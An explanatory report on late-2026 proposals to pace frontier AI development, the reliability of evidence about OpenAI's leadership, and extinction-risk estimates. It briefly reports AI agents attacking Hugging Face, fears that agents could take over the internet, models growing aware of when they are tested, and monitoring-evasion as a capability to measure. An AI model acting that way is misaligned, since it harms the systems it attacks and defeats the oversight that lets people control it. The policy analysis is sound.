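In reply to Robinson, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure". However, some models had already exceeded that limit in July, by OpenAI's own account. The company's decision to stop training in August better supports the spokesperson's claim, although it came after the accident.

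Nuclear plants and airports are careful partly because regulators license them, inspect them without relying on what their operators choose to publish, and can shut them down. Robinson's comparison with them leaves this out, though he seems to accept the point, since he concluded that stronger incentives for safety would have to come "from outside the company".

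## Attempts by competing laboratories to slow down together

In 2026 several people who run frontier laboratories came to think, like Robinson, that the companies needed outside help. They said AI might soon advance too fast for safety work to keep up, and that competition made it hard for any company to slow down alone. They call their remedy pacing, or deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance.

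### Trust, checking and the law

Two laboratories might promise each other not to train anything stronger than their current models for six months. If only one keeps the promise, it ends the six months far behind. Both may want to wait but keep training anyway, because each expects the other to cheat.

A promise to slow down is also hard to check. Outsiders see the models a laboratory sells, but it could release nothing for six months while it trained a much stronger model for its own researchers. To catch this, somebody would have to look at its training runs, its use of chips and the work its AI agents do on the next model. These are among a laboratory's most valuable secrets, and it will not show them to a competitor.

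Laboratories that agreed to wait might break the law, even if they trusted each other completely. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids American companies to agree on unreasonable restraints of trade, and a deal between competitors to hold back their products is a classic example. Good intentions are a weak defence. The National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap designs would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978, holding that competitors cannot justify such a ban by claiming that competition itself is harmful. European law is also strict. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million over an agreement, which also involved Daimler, not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required.

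A court might treat an agreement to delay dangerous AI more leniently than the carmakers' deal because its purpose would be much better, but the companies could not count on that. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September 2026 essay that set out his plan, Amodei called some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" and said they would need government support.

Some arrangements carry less legal risk. A company may set its own limit and hope that others copy it, as long as the companies have not agreed to this. The US Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it does not intend to sue over a plan, though this would not prevent a private lawsuit or a European case. The safest route is a law that imposes the same limit on everyone, because the companies would then be following a statute rather than an agreement among themselves.

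### The employees' statement

In July 2026, employees of frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, which had 1,386 signatures by September. They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions that would let the world control the speed of automated AI development. They wanted the option to slow down later but did not call for a slowdown yet.

The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's Shane Legg. These people have more influence over the pace of AI than almost anyone, yet they were asking a government for tools to limit it. They explained that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. John Schulman, now at Thinking Machines, hoped signing would help establish "common knowledge" that coordination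 might be necessary. This could help because a company that privately wants to slow down may not realise how many people at its competitors agree. He also wanted laboratories to start designing the tools before the government got involved.

Signing did not commit anyone to anything, and the signatories could have disagreed about almost every detail. Sutskever, who also signed, wrote that pacing works only if it is international and that doing it badly could make things worse.

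### Amodei's plan

Amodei wrote in September that the calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because nobody could have used the extra time well. He compared studying the alignment of the models of that period to trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. He now favoured slowing down because AI was speeding up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar group of more capable agents could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if companies spent it on alignment.

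His plan has three parts. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify compliance.

The evaluators matter most for trust, because they could tell competitors and the public whether a company was keeping its promises without revealing how its models work. They would examine both the training process and the finished models, and would report incidents. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three things for them to monitor: how much of the research AI does by itself, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the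 company divides its computing power. If a company had promised to limit automated research, a steep rise in the share done by AI alone would be a reason to ask questions.

Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks. But bank supervisors have legal powers, whereas Anthropic invited its evaluators and could presumably ask them to leave. Supervisors may also fail to act on what they find. Federal Reserve supervisors found serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in 2023, but the Fed's own review concluded that they had not forced the bank to fix them quickly enough.

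*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Musk both responded favourably to the essay. Altman promised evaluators similar access at OpenAI, though admitting inspectors is easier to agree to than a pace of development.

In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and pacing of frontier development more generally. He still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian countries might then build advanced AI first. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that states should be free to go further than the federal law in most areas, and that obeying it should not protect a company from liability for harm. Mowshowitz agrees with both points but thinks even the standard Anthropic wants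 others to copy is far too low.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, between the two essays, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the one-page document asks for four layers of checks, including outside assessment and independent board-level supervision. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". It contains no limit on speed and no penalties, and Gan's model of the race suggests that such an agreement would not slow the companies down.

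The accord could still make it easier for the companies to slow down together. It extends the principle of outside evaluation to xAI and Meta, each of which has a founder with great power over decisions. Altman has cited the companies' promise to develop safety standards as a basis for discussing common limits. But a president's approval does not exempt companies from competition law, so they would need a statute, or careful legal advice, before agreeing on a limit.

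Basu reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord's text is consistent with both views because it mentions future "laws or regulations" without describing any.

### Pretraining loss as a speed limit

Laboratories that agree to limit the pace of AI development need a way to measure it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, Pachocki proposed using pretraining loss for this, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training.

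Before each new fragment of text, the model gives every possible fragment a probability. The loss for that fragment is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the one that actually came next. Suppose the text reads "The capital of France is Paris" and the model gave "Paris" a probability of 90%. The loss is −ln(0.9), or about 0.11. If it gave the next fragment only 50%, the loss there is 0.69, and the average over the two is 0.40. A perfect prediction would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss. A loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2, which is the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely fragments.

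Pachocki wants AI developers to adopt common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not to cross each one until they reach a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). One such milestone would be a successor to today's method of reading a model's chain of thought. OpenAI puts GPT-3.5's loss at about 0.99 and GPT-4's at about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki wants the limits because he expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68, though he does not know what they will be, and because he expects models to become harder to audit and more aware of when they are being tested.

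There may not be much time to agree on the first limit. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the newer rate and almost three years at the old one. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord raised the possibility that the acceleration could partly be an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test data are limited. Mowshowitz doubts that an artefact explains the curve.

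Companies also divide text into fragments differently. If one model treats a word as a single fragment and gives it a probability of 50%, its loss is 0.69. A second model might split the word in two and give each half about 71%. It is equally good at predicting the whole word, but its average loss per fragment is 0.35. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more fragments per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit. An independent body could probably fix this by testing every model on the same text and dividing the total loss by the number of characters.

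### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed OpenAI's figures and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The most serious is that it ignores reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Kaplan compared the losses of four OpenAI models with their results on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures:

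| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Similarly, three versions of Claude Sonnet have nearly identical losses, but their scores rise from 130 to 140.

Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily cheat by changing their training so that the loss gets worse but the model does not. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model that never produced the letter Z could still be very useful, but it would assign zero probability to any text containing that letter, so its loss would be infinite. An auditor would easily spot this trick but might miss a subtler one.

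The third drawback is that if a rule limited only pretraining, companies would probably put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks in which models are scored. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), the company says there is evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents.

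Kaplan would keep track of loss but add three measures: the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Embedded evaluators would check the results. Together these measures cover much more of what makes a model dangerous than loss alone, but a company could make a model look weaker by testing it carelessly, and a model able to evade monitoring might hide that ability. The effect on research is especially hard to measure, as Anthropic showed in November when it made two different statements about whether it had reached its own threshold.

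The two companies disagree less than the exchange suggests. Pachocki had proposed using "other measurements" alongside loss and acknowledged that loss misses later training, so Kaplan's argument is strongest against a limit on loss alone. Larsen and colleagues think even this simple limit would be worth adopting if a reasonable third party judged compliance. Pachocki did not say who would judge it.

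Larsen and colleagues worry more about discoveries that companies make but cannot use. If researchers keep finding better training methods while a limit is in force, a company that breaks the limit or waits for it to end could use them to advance very quickly. Anyone who stole the methods could also use them straight away. They would therefore limit research on pretraining methods as well as the largest training runs.

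Limiting the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable would restrict that research directly, but it is hard to decide which work counts. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would exclude safety research and some product work, but would count doubtful cases as capability research so that companies could not escape the limit by renaming projects. Inspectors would then have to classify what thousands of chips were doing, which is harder than checking one number. A cap on each model's training computation would be simpler but could miss a lot. Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, California's legal threshold for a frontier model.

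### The case against pacing

Sacks argues that the companies are already free to slow down. He is right that no law stopped OpenAI from suspending some training in August or Anthropic from postponing its next model, but a company that waits alone risks falling behind its competitors. Anthropic's own wait before using a new model in its research is 14 days, while Amodei wants 60 to 90 days for everyone. The difference roughly indicates how much longer he thinks Anthropic could wait if its competitors had to do the same. Sacks could fairly reply that if 60 days are necessary for safety, Anthropic should wait that long now.

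Competition with China is a harder objection to answer. If American companies delayed for longer than their lead over Chinese ones, a less careful developer that American evaluators could not inspect might reach dangerous capabilities first. Amodei replies that the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions and that the United States has other ways to hold China back. He supports three bills meant to restrict Chinese access to advanced chips. His argument justifies a delay of limited length, but under his approach China would have to cooperate on safety while the United States tries to keep it behind. The two governments have at least taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

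Other critics suspect that pacing would mainly protect the companies already in front. Karpf agrees with Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing it. He doubts that the industry should regulate itself. Whether pacing would protect the leading companies depends more on the form of the rule than on Amodei's motives. A fixed ceiling like Pachocki's would let weaker companies catch up, which is a real sacrifice for whoever is ahead. A rule that let every company improve by the same amount each year would preserve the leader's advantage, and expensive audits would be hardest on newcomers. The leading companies could also save money on research while selling their existing models for longer, and benefits of this kind make competition authorities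 suspicious of such agreements.

### What the companies have done so far

By early December 2026, the companies had disclosed more and delayed some work, but they had not agreed on a limit.

| Measure | Done | Promised or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic has begun working with them | OpenAI promised similar access; the accord calls for outside evaluators at all six signatories |
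| Delays | OpenAI suspended some training in August and September; Anthropic postponed pretraining until January | A law to pace the whole frontier |
| Wait before a new model helps to improve later ones | Anthropic adopted a 14-day rule for itself | 60 to 90 days for every company |
| Shared measurements | OpenAI and Anthropic published loss curves | A common limit, a milestone for lifting it and someone to judge compliance |
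| Work with China | Steps towards an incident hotline | Limits that both countries could verify |

Each company chose its delays independently, so the delays did not test whether competitors would keep an agreement. The publication of loss curves came closer to cooperation. Pachocki wrote that publishing OpenAI's curve would give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood, and Anthropic responded with its own curve twelve days later. Because the two companies used different data and units, outsiders can compare the shapes of the curves but cannot tell which company is ahead. Mowshowitz has called on Google and the other developers to publish their curves.

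## How far the public record can be trusted

Most of what outsiders know about the conduct of OpenAI and Anthropic comes from emails, testimony, leaks and journalism, largely from people with money or a reputation at stake. This evidence is harder to check than the companies' published loss curves, which outsiders can test against later models. A court might have resolved some of the contradictions between accounts, but Goldman reported that the jury in Musk's lawsuit decided only that he had sued too late.

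### Six kinds of source

| Kind of source | What it can establish | How it can mislead | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents written at the time | What people wrote before they knew how events would turn out | Writers make mistakes, and somebody chose which pages to release | Highest |
| Sworn testimony | First-hand accounts that the other side could challenge | Memories fade, and witnesses repeat what others told them | High for what the witness saw |
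| Company reports | The company's position, and faults it admits | Companies can leave out whatever embarrasses them | High for admissions, low for reassurance |
| On-record interviews | A named person's claim, which others can dispute | Nobody cross-examines the speaker | Moderate |
| Anonymous sources | Facts that employees could not safely reveal | Readers cannot judge the source's motives, or tell whether two articles used the same person | Moderate with documents, otherwise low |
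| Memoirs and resignation letters | The writer's reasons and experiences | Writers know the ending and want to justify their choices | Moderate for events, low for predictions |

Even a document from the time needs interpreting. According to Business Insider's *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, former OpenAI safety researcher Rosie Campbell testified that she signed the November 2023 letter demanding Altman's return because she feared OpenAI's staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. Without that testimony, her signature would look like a vote of confidence in Altman.

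Documents can also contradict each other. The New Yorker, citing notes from the time, reported that Holden Karnofsky, Daniela Amodei's husband and then an OpenAI director, voted against creating the capped-profit company. The official minutes record that he abstained, and OpenAI says several employees remember him abstaining.

Witnesses under oath risk prosecution if they lie, but they can still be vague or mistaken. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever often says he does not remember. Toner disputes his account of the brief merger talks with Anthropic. Very broad questions draw out even less information. The Mendocino Voice reported that when Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked Altman whether he was completely trustworthy, Altman paused and said, "I think so."

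Company reports are most believable when they hurt the company. OpenAI had good reason to leave out the early warnings it missed before its agents attacked Hugging Face, so its admission deserves more trust than its statements that it has fixed the problem. The main charge in Toner's 2024 interview, which Hetzner covered, became somewhat more credible when she repeated it under oath two years later. Her testimony makes it less likely that she made the charge up for publicity, but she is still the only witness.

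### One allegation, step by step

Sutskever's memo about Altman shows how these kinds of source mix. One section has the heading "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". Mira is Murati, Jason is the lawyer Jason Kwon, and the DSB is the Deployment Safety Board. The allegation concerns the release of GPT-4 Turbo in 2023, and it changed as it passed from person to person:

- **2023:** By Murati's account, Altman wrongly told her that OpenAI's legal department had cleared the model to skip the board's review. She gave Sutskever her screenshots, and he put them in his memo without speaking to Kwon.
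- **March 2025:** Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, published the story in an extract from her biography of Altman. In a commentary on the extract, Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #12*, took it to mean that the model had skipped the review.
- **October 2025:** Sutskever testified that he did not know whether the model had gone through the board, or whether Altman had wanted it to. "But back then, I thought I knew it", he said.
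- **6 May 2026:** The jury watched Murati's recorded testimony. She said Altman's statement was false, and that she had made sure the model went through the board. Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, does not name the model, but the details match.
- **7 May 2026:** Molo asked his expert, David Schizer, to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. The jury also watched testimony from Tasha McCauley, which Business Insider reported as a claim about the model's launch in India. The Indian tests had used an early GPT-4 about a year before GPT-4 Turbo came out, so McCauley or the reporter seems to have merged two incidents.

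A dispute about what a lawyer had said thus became a claim that OpenAI had released a model without any review. The original, narrower claim has the best evidence, which is Kwon's message to Murati. But the message cannot show whether Altman lied, misremembered or misunderstood a conversation. Altman denies trying to deceive the board, and nobody has published his exchange with Kwon. Sutskever testified that he had fully believed what Murati told him, but he now thinks second-hand knowledge "is an invitation for further investigation".

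### How many witnesses there are

Molo told the court that seven former OpenAI officials had called Altman untrustworthy, according to DW. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if each had seen different things, because Sutskever got most or all of his screenshots from Murati, and McCauley received Sutskever's memo. According to Field, Toner testified that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had materially advanced the board's own. Murati is the original source for all these accounts on GPT-4 Turbo.

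The directors also did not disclose how much of their evidence had come from Murati. They felt unable to reveal this, according to a passage by Hagey quoted in Reece (2025). Outsiders therefore could not tell in 2023 that one person had supplied so much of the case.

Murati now runs a competing laboratory, so she has an interest in how people see Altman. But she first put her complaints about his management in writing in September 2022, when she was still one of his senior executives and had no rival company.

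Other charges do not depend on her. Toner asked for the GPT-4 safety paperwork herself, Sutskever described his own dealings with Altman over Jakub Pachocki, and Amodei's notes about the Microsoft contract concern events four years before the memo. At least three people have therefore described separate events. All three fell out with Altman, and two now run competing laboratories, but it is unlikely that they all invented similar complaints.

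The memo's weakest claims passed through several people. Sutskever wrote that Y Combinator, the startup investor Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap, and he did not check it with Lightcap. The New Yorker later interviewed several of Y Combinator's founders and partners and concluded that the parting was not entirely mutual, a milder claim than the memo's but one with better evidence. Altman denies that Y Combinator fired him, and its co-founder Paul Graham has said publicly that the partners only wanted him to choose between Y Combinator and OpenAI.

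### Fifty-two pages or about seventy

News reports disagree about the length of Sutskever's evidence, most likely because he wrote two memos. The one about Altman has 52 pages and became Exhibit 19 in Musk's lawsuit. The New Yorker described about 70 pages of messages and personnel documents, with explanatory text, behind the memos on Altman and Brockman. If that figure covers everything, the Brockman memo accounts for roughly 18 pages, but nobody has published that memo, so its length is unconfirmed.

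Musk's lawyers did not have the Brockman memo when they deposed Sutskever. One of them, Molo, complained that Sutskever's side had failed to hand it over, and Sutskever's lawyer replied that Musk's side had never asked for it. The public has therefore heard far more of Sutskever's case against Altman than of his case against Brockman.

### The New Yorker investigation

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation of Altman in April 2026 that ran to 16,000 words, according to *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*, a podcast interview about the article (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026). They interviewed more than 100 people with first-hand knowledge of how Altman does business, and spoke to Altman more than a dozen times. They also read Sutskever's memos and more than 200 pages of documents connected with Amodei.

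The reporters printed Altman's replies beside the accusations, which makes the article much more useful than a list of complaints. In many of the replies he says he does not recall an exchange, which is weaker than a denial. The reporters acknowledged that neither Sutskever's memos nor Amodei's notes contain a "smoking gun". They also spent months investigating a damaging rumour about Altman's private life that people at competing companies had repeated to them, and reported finding no evidence for it.

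Some of the harshest judgements in the article come from an unnamed board member. Readers cannot tell whether this person voted to dismiss Altman and so had a decision to defend. The trial the next month supported the article's account of Kwon's message but added Murati's statement that the model had gone through the review after all.

Shorter reports made the article's claims sound firmer. Farrow and Marantz wrote that some directors saw the memos as "confirmation" of what they already believed. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) changed this to "proof". The change matters because people who already distrust someone need very little evidence to feel that their view is confirmed.

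Courtroom reporting can contain simpler errors. Khaleej Times reported that Murati accused Altman of "creating chaos", while Bloomberg reported that she said this of Musk. Bloomberg's version is probably a mistake, since Murati joined OpenAI a few months after Musk left.

### Two books and a dossier

Hagey's biography, *The Optimist* (2025), draws on more than 250 interviews, including some with Altman. Al-Sibai reported in *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI* that the extract about Altman's dismissal was based on dozens of interviews with insiders. A few months later, lawyers read parts of the extract to Sutskever under oath, a rare test for journalism. He confirmed that he had been waiting for the board's balance to change, but denied Hagey's claim that he had expected employees to cheer.

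Sutskever also said he had not spoken to Hagey and did not know who had. She must have learned about his thoughts from other people or from documents, and she described the event accurately but got his feelings slightly wrong. Readers should probably expect similar errors in any book that describes the thoughts of someone its author did not interview.

Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, also from 2025, is based on about 300 interviews, many of them with current and former OpenAI staff, though the company declined to cooperate. According to Drilled's summary, Hao argues that AI is a colonial project in which companies extract labour, land, minerals and water. Readers should allow for that view when judging which facts she chose and how she framed them, but it does not make the facts wrong.

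Hao mistakenly wrote that a data centre Google proposed in Cerrillos, Chile, could need more than 1,000 times as much water as the whole local population. Hao (2025) explained in a published correction that a government document had given residents' water use in litres when the figures were in cubic metres, which are 1,000 times larger. With the right units, the data centre could use 5.33 billion litres a year, about 1.05 times the 5.10 billion that residents used. She accepted responsibility for not checking whether the original figure made sense.

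Andy Masley, who found the error, heads an effective altruism organisation in Washington, according to WIRED (2025). He still disagrees with the corrected figure, and his article *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use* puts the ratio at about 0.22. Hao uses the most water Google would be allowed to draw, and says there is no agreed way to estimate how much less it would really use. Masley's number may be closer to normal use, but Hao's new wording, that the data centre "could use" this much, is defensible.

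The mistaken water figure has little bearing on Hao's account of OpenAI's leaders. Masley could check the figure against other public numbers, but readers can't check an anonymous employee's memory of a meeting that way. For those memories, they rely on Hao's own checks and on whatever later emerges in court.

The OpenAI Files, which appeared in June 2025, are mostly a collection of earlier investigations rather than a third large one. Two nonprofit watchdogs, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, compiled them from legal complaints, open letters, social media and news reports. Nolan (2025), in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, noted that news outlets had already published much of the material, and that OpenAI did not respond to her request for comment. The compilers wanted OpenAI to reform, so they gathered evidence of problems rather than a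 balanced sample of its conduct. The Files are useful for finding the original documents, but an article by Hao and a quotation from it in the Files are still only one source.

### Lawyers, experts and publishers

Lawsuits have produced the best evidence about OpenAI, but each side chose the emails and diary entries that helped its case, as the competing extracts from Brockman's journal showed. At Sutskever's deposition, OpenAI's lawyer objected that Musk's team had given Sutskever exhibits with highlighted passages, while the other lawyers had received clean copies. Molo agreed that the highlighting was not in the originals.

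Lawyers also influence what witnesses reveal. In October 2025, Sutskever's lawyer told him not to say how much his OpenAI shares were worth. Sutskever said OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees, but he was not sure. At the trial in May, he put the stake at about $7 billion, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. Musk's lawyers wanted the judge to treat him as a hostile witness because of the shares. She refused, but gave both sides more freedom in questioning him. He helped both sides, criticising Altman's conduct but supporting OpenAI's claim that Musk had never negotiated special promises.

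Schizer's evidence differed because he had not witnessed any of the events. He charged $1,500 an hour and estimated that he had earned between $300,000 and $375,000, Piedmont Exedra reported. His fee does not make his views on charity law wrong, but he assumed facts that Molo supplied, and one of them conflicted with Murati's testimony to the same jury the day before.

OpenAI's supporters have interests too. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, predicted that history would judge Altman "no more flawed than anyone, more virtuous than most". Mowshowitz quotes this defence and disagrees with it, but points out that Achiam had recently criticised some of OpenAI's legal tactics in public. That criticism makes Achiam's praise a little more credible.

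Some publishers and journalists also have business or legal ties to AI companies. OpenAI has an agreement with Condé Nast, which owns The New Yorker, to show Condé Nast's content in search results. Farrow and Marantz are parties to a class action against Anthropic over the use of their books. They disclosed both facts in the article. News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal, signed a licensing deal with OpenAI in 2024.

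The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and about five months later it published Daniel Kokotajlo's account of the Indian tests. A conflict of interest like this is a good reason to look for a second source, but dismissing the story because of it would have been a mistake, since Microsoft first denied part of the account and then confirmed it.

Reporters and lawyers also use each other's material. Hagey's article was an exhibit at Sutskever's deposition, and the press then reported extracts from the deposition. At the trial, Molo tried to bring up the New Yorker investigation while questioning Altman, according to Tech Brew. An accusation can become better known each time it is repeated in this way, without anyone finding new evidence for it.

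### Why OpenAI looks worst on paper

OpenAI has faced far more scrutiny than its competitors. It has had a lawsuit from its co-founder Elon Musk, a failed attempt to dismiss its chief executive, two state investigations and many former employees willing to talk. Anyone can read the emails in which Musk asked for control of the company. Most of what outsiders know about DeepMind's safety agreement with Google comes from an unnamed person familiar with the deal. No lawsuit by a founder has forced Anthropic to release its private messages.

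Counting known scandals is a poor way to compare the laboratories. Suppose two laboratories each had 20 serious lapses, and outsiders discovered 60% of them at one and 10% at the other. The first would appear to have had 12 lapses and the second 2.

People who know the industry do not generally rank OpenAI last. In the spring of 2025, Mowshowitz, one of Altman's harshest critics, thought OpenAI had handled its releases less responsibly than Anthropic but better than several others, including Meta and xAI. Musk's lawyers called Campbell to criticise OpenAI, but she testified that the approach to safety at Musk's company, xAI, was probably worse. She had never worked at xAI, however, and the trial produced few documents about its safety practices that could confirm her view.

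## What the record can show about extinction risk

Even if Musk's lawyers had proved every accusation against Altman, they would have shown very little about whether AI could kill everyone. People who connect the two usually argue that the leaders of these companies are unreliable, so their safety work is weaker than they claim, and that the companies will build dangerous systems, the safeguards will fail, and humanity will die out. Emails, testimony and journalism support the first steps of this argument much better than the last ones.

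### From misconduct to extinction

| Step | What documents and testimony can show | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders are unreliable | Who said what, and often whether it was true | Little |
| Safety work is weaker than claimed | Staffing, deadlines, skipped reviews and missed alerts | Audits of whether the tests find real dangers |
| Companies will build dangerous systems | Plans, spending and intentions | Evidence of what future training methods can produce |
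| Safeguards will fail | Past failures and their causes | Experiments on controlling and monitoring much stronger models |
| Humanity will die out | Almost nothing | Evidence that nobody could survive, adapt or recover |

Evidence that a lab's leaders are unreliable does not by itself show that its safety work is weak. WilmerHale found that OpenAI's directors had dismissed Altman because they no longer trusted him, not because of concerns about product safety. Jacob Coxon's complaint when he resigned did not depend on anyone being dishonest. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it was under, not fake.

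The last step, from catastrophe to extinction, is the hardest to support. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that anyone predicting extinction has to explain why intervention, survival and recovery would all fail. People live in many places and circumstances, and some would probably adapt even to an unprecedented disaster. For example, if AI agents shut down a continent's electricity supply for a year, millions might die, but farmers on other continents would still grow food. An engineered disease could spread much further, but anyone predicting extinction would still have to account for remote islands and people with natural resistance.

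Sienicki and Sienicki treat permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose control of their future, separately from extinction. It might happen gradually and without any disaster, as institutions hand more decisions to AI. Corporate documents would be better evidence here, because contracts and charters show who has authority over decisions and who could take it back.

Some arguments that AI is likely to cause human extinction do not depend on the character of the laboratories' leaders. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) set out the view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has warned about AI for many years. They argue that AI will not stop improving at the human level, that AI much smarter than people will very probably pursue goals, and that with current methods those goals will very probably be the wrong ones. They expect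 the result to be extinction. If they are right, replacing every chief executive with a more honest one would help only if the new ones stopped building such systems.

Their evidence that AI can far surpass people includes the board game Go. Within a year, AI went from never winning a match against any human professional to never losing one against the best. But Go has fixed rules, and a program can practise by playing millions of games against itself, whereas an AI cannot practise taking over the world that way. The argument and this objection to it do not depend on what Altman told his board.

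### An illustrative calculation

A simple, illustrative calculation shows how much evidence of misconduct could matter. Let A be the chance that somebody builds a system able to cause extinction, and F the chance that the safeguards then fail. If failure means extinction, the total risk is A × F.

Suppose F is 25%, or odds of 1 to 3. If evidence of misconduct triples those odds to 3 to 3, F rises to 50%.

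| | Before the evidence (F = 25%) | After the evidence (F = 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| A = 1% | 0.25% | 0.5% |
| A = 50% | 12.5% | 25% |

The evidence doubles the risk whatever the value of A. But if one person thinks A is 1% and another thinks it is 50%, their estimates of the risk will still differ fiftyfold, even if they agree about all the emails and testimony.

If a record like OpenAI's is three times as likely at a lab whose safeguards will fail as at one whose safeguards will work, seeing that record should triple the estimated odds of failure. Nobody knows the real ratio. It may be close to one for boardroom disputes, because plenty of companies with evasive executives and quarrelling founders make safe products. It is probably higher for the alerts OpenAI missed before its agents attacked Hugging Face, because those concern the safeguards themselves.

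The starting value of F also matters. For someone who already puts F at 90%, tripling the odds raises it only to about 96%. Evidence of misconduct should therefore change committed pessimists' views little, and matter more to people who think careful companies could make advanced AI safe.

The calculation leaves out the possibility that misconduct also raises A, since a company that cuts corners may build a dangerous system sooner. It also assumes that every failure would kill everyone. If only one failure in ten did, all four totals in the table would be ten times smaller.

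### What insiders predict

Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but gave no probability. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) printed replies from two researchers who were still at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He considers the current risk low, according to Maxwell's *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (2026). Samuel Marks wrote that human extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" could happen in the next few years, and that more senior employees were generally more concerned.

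*Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI in the very near term, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

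Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped make today's models possible, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger. He has given several estimates of the odds of a catastrophe. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports 10% to 20%, and Bensinger and colleagues quote two others.

| Person | What might happen | When | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
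| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Within ten years | More than 10% |
| Amodei | AI destroys humanity | Not given | 10% to 25% |
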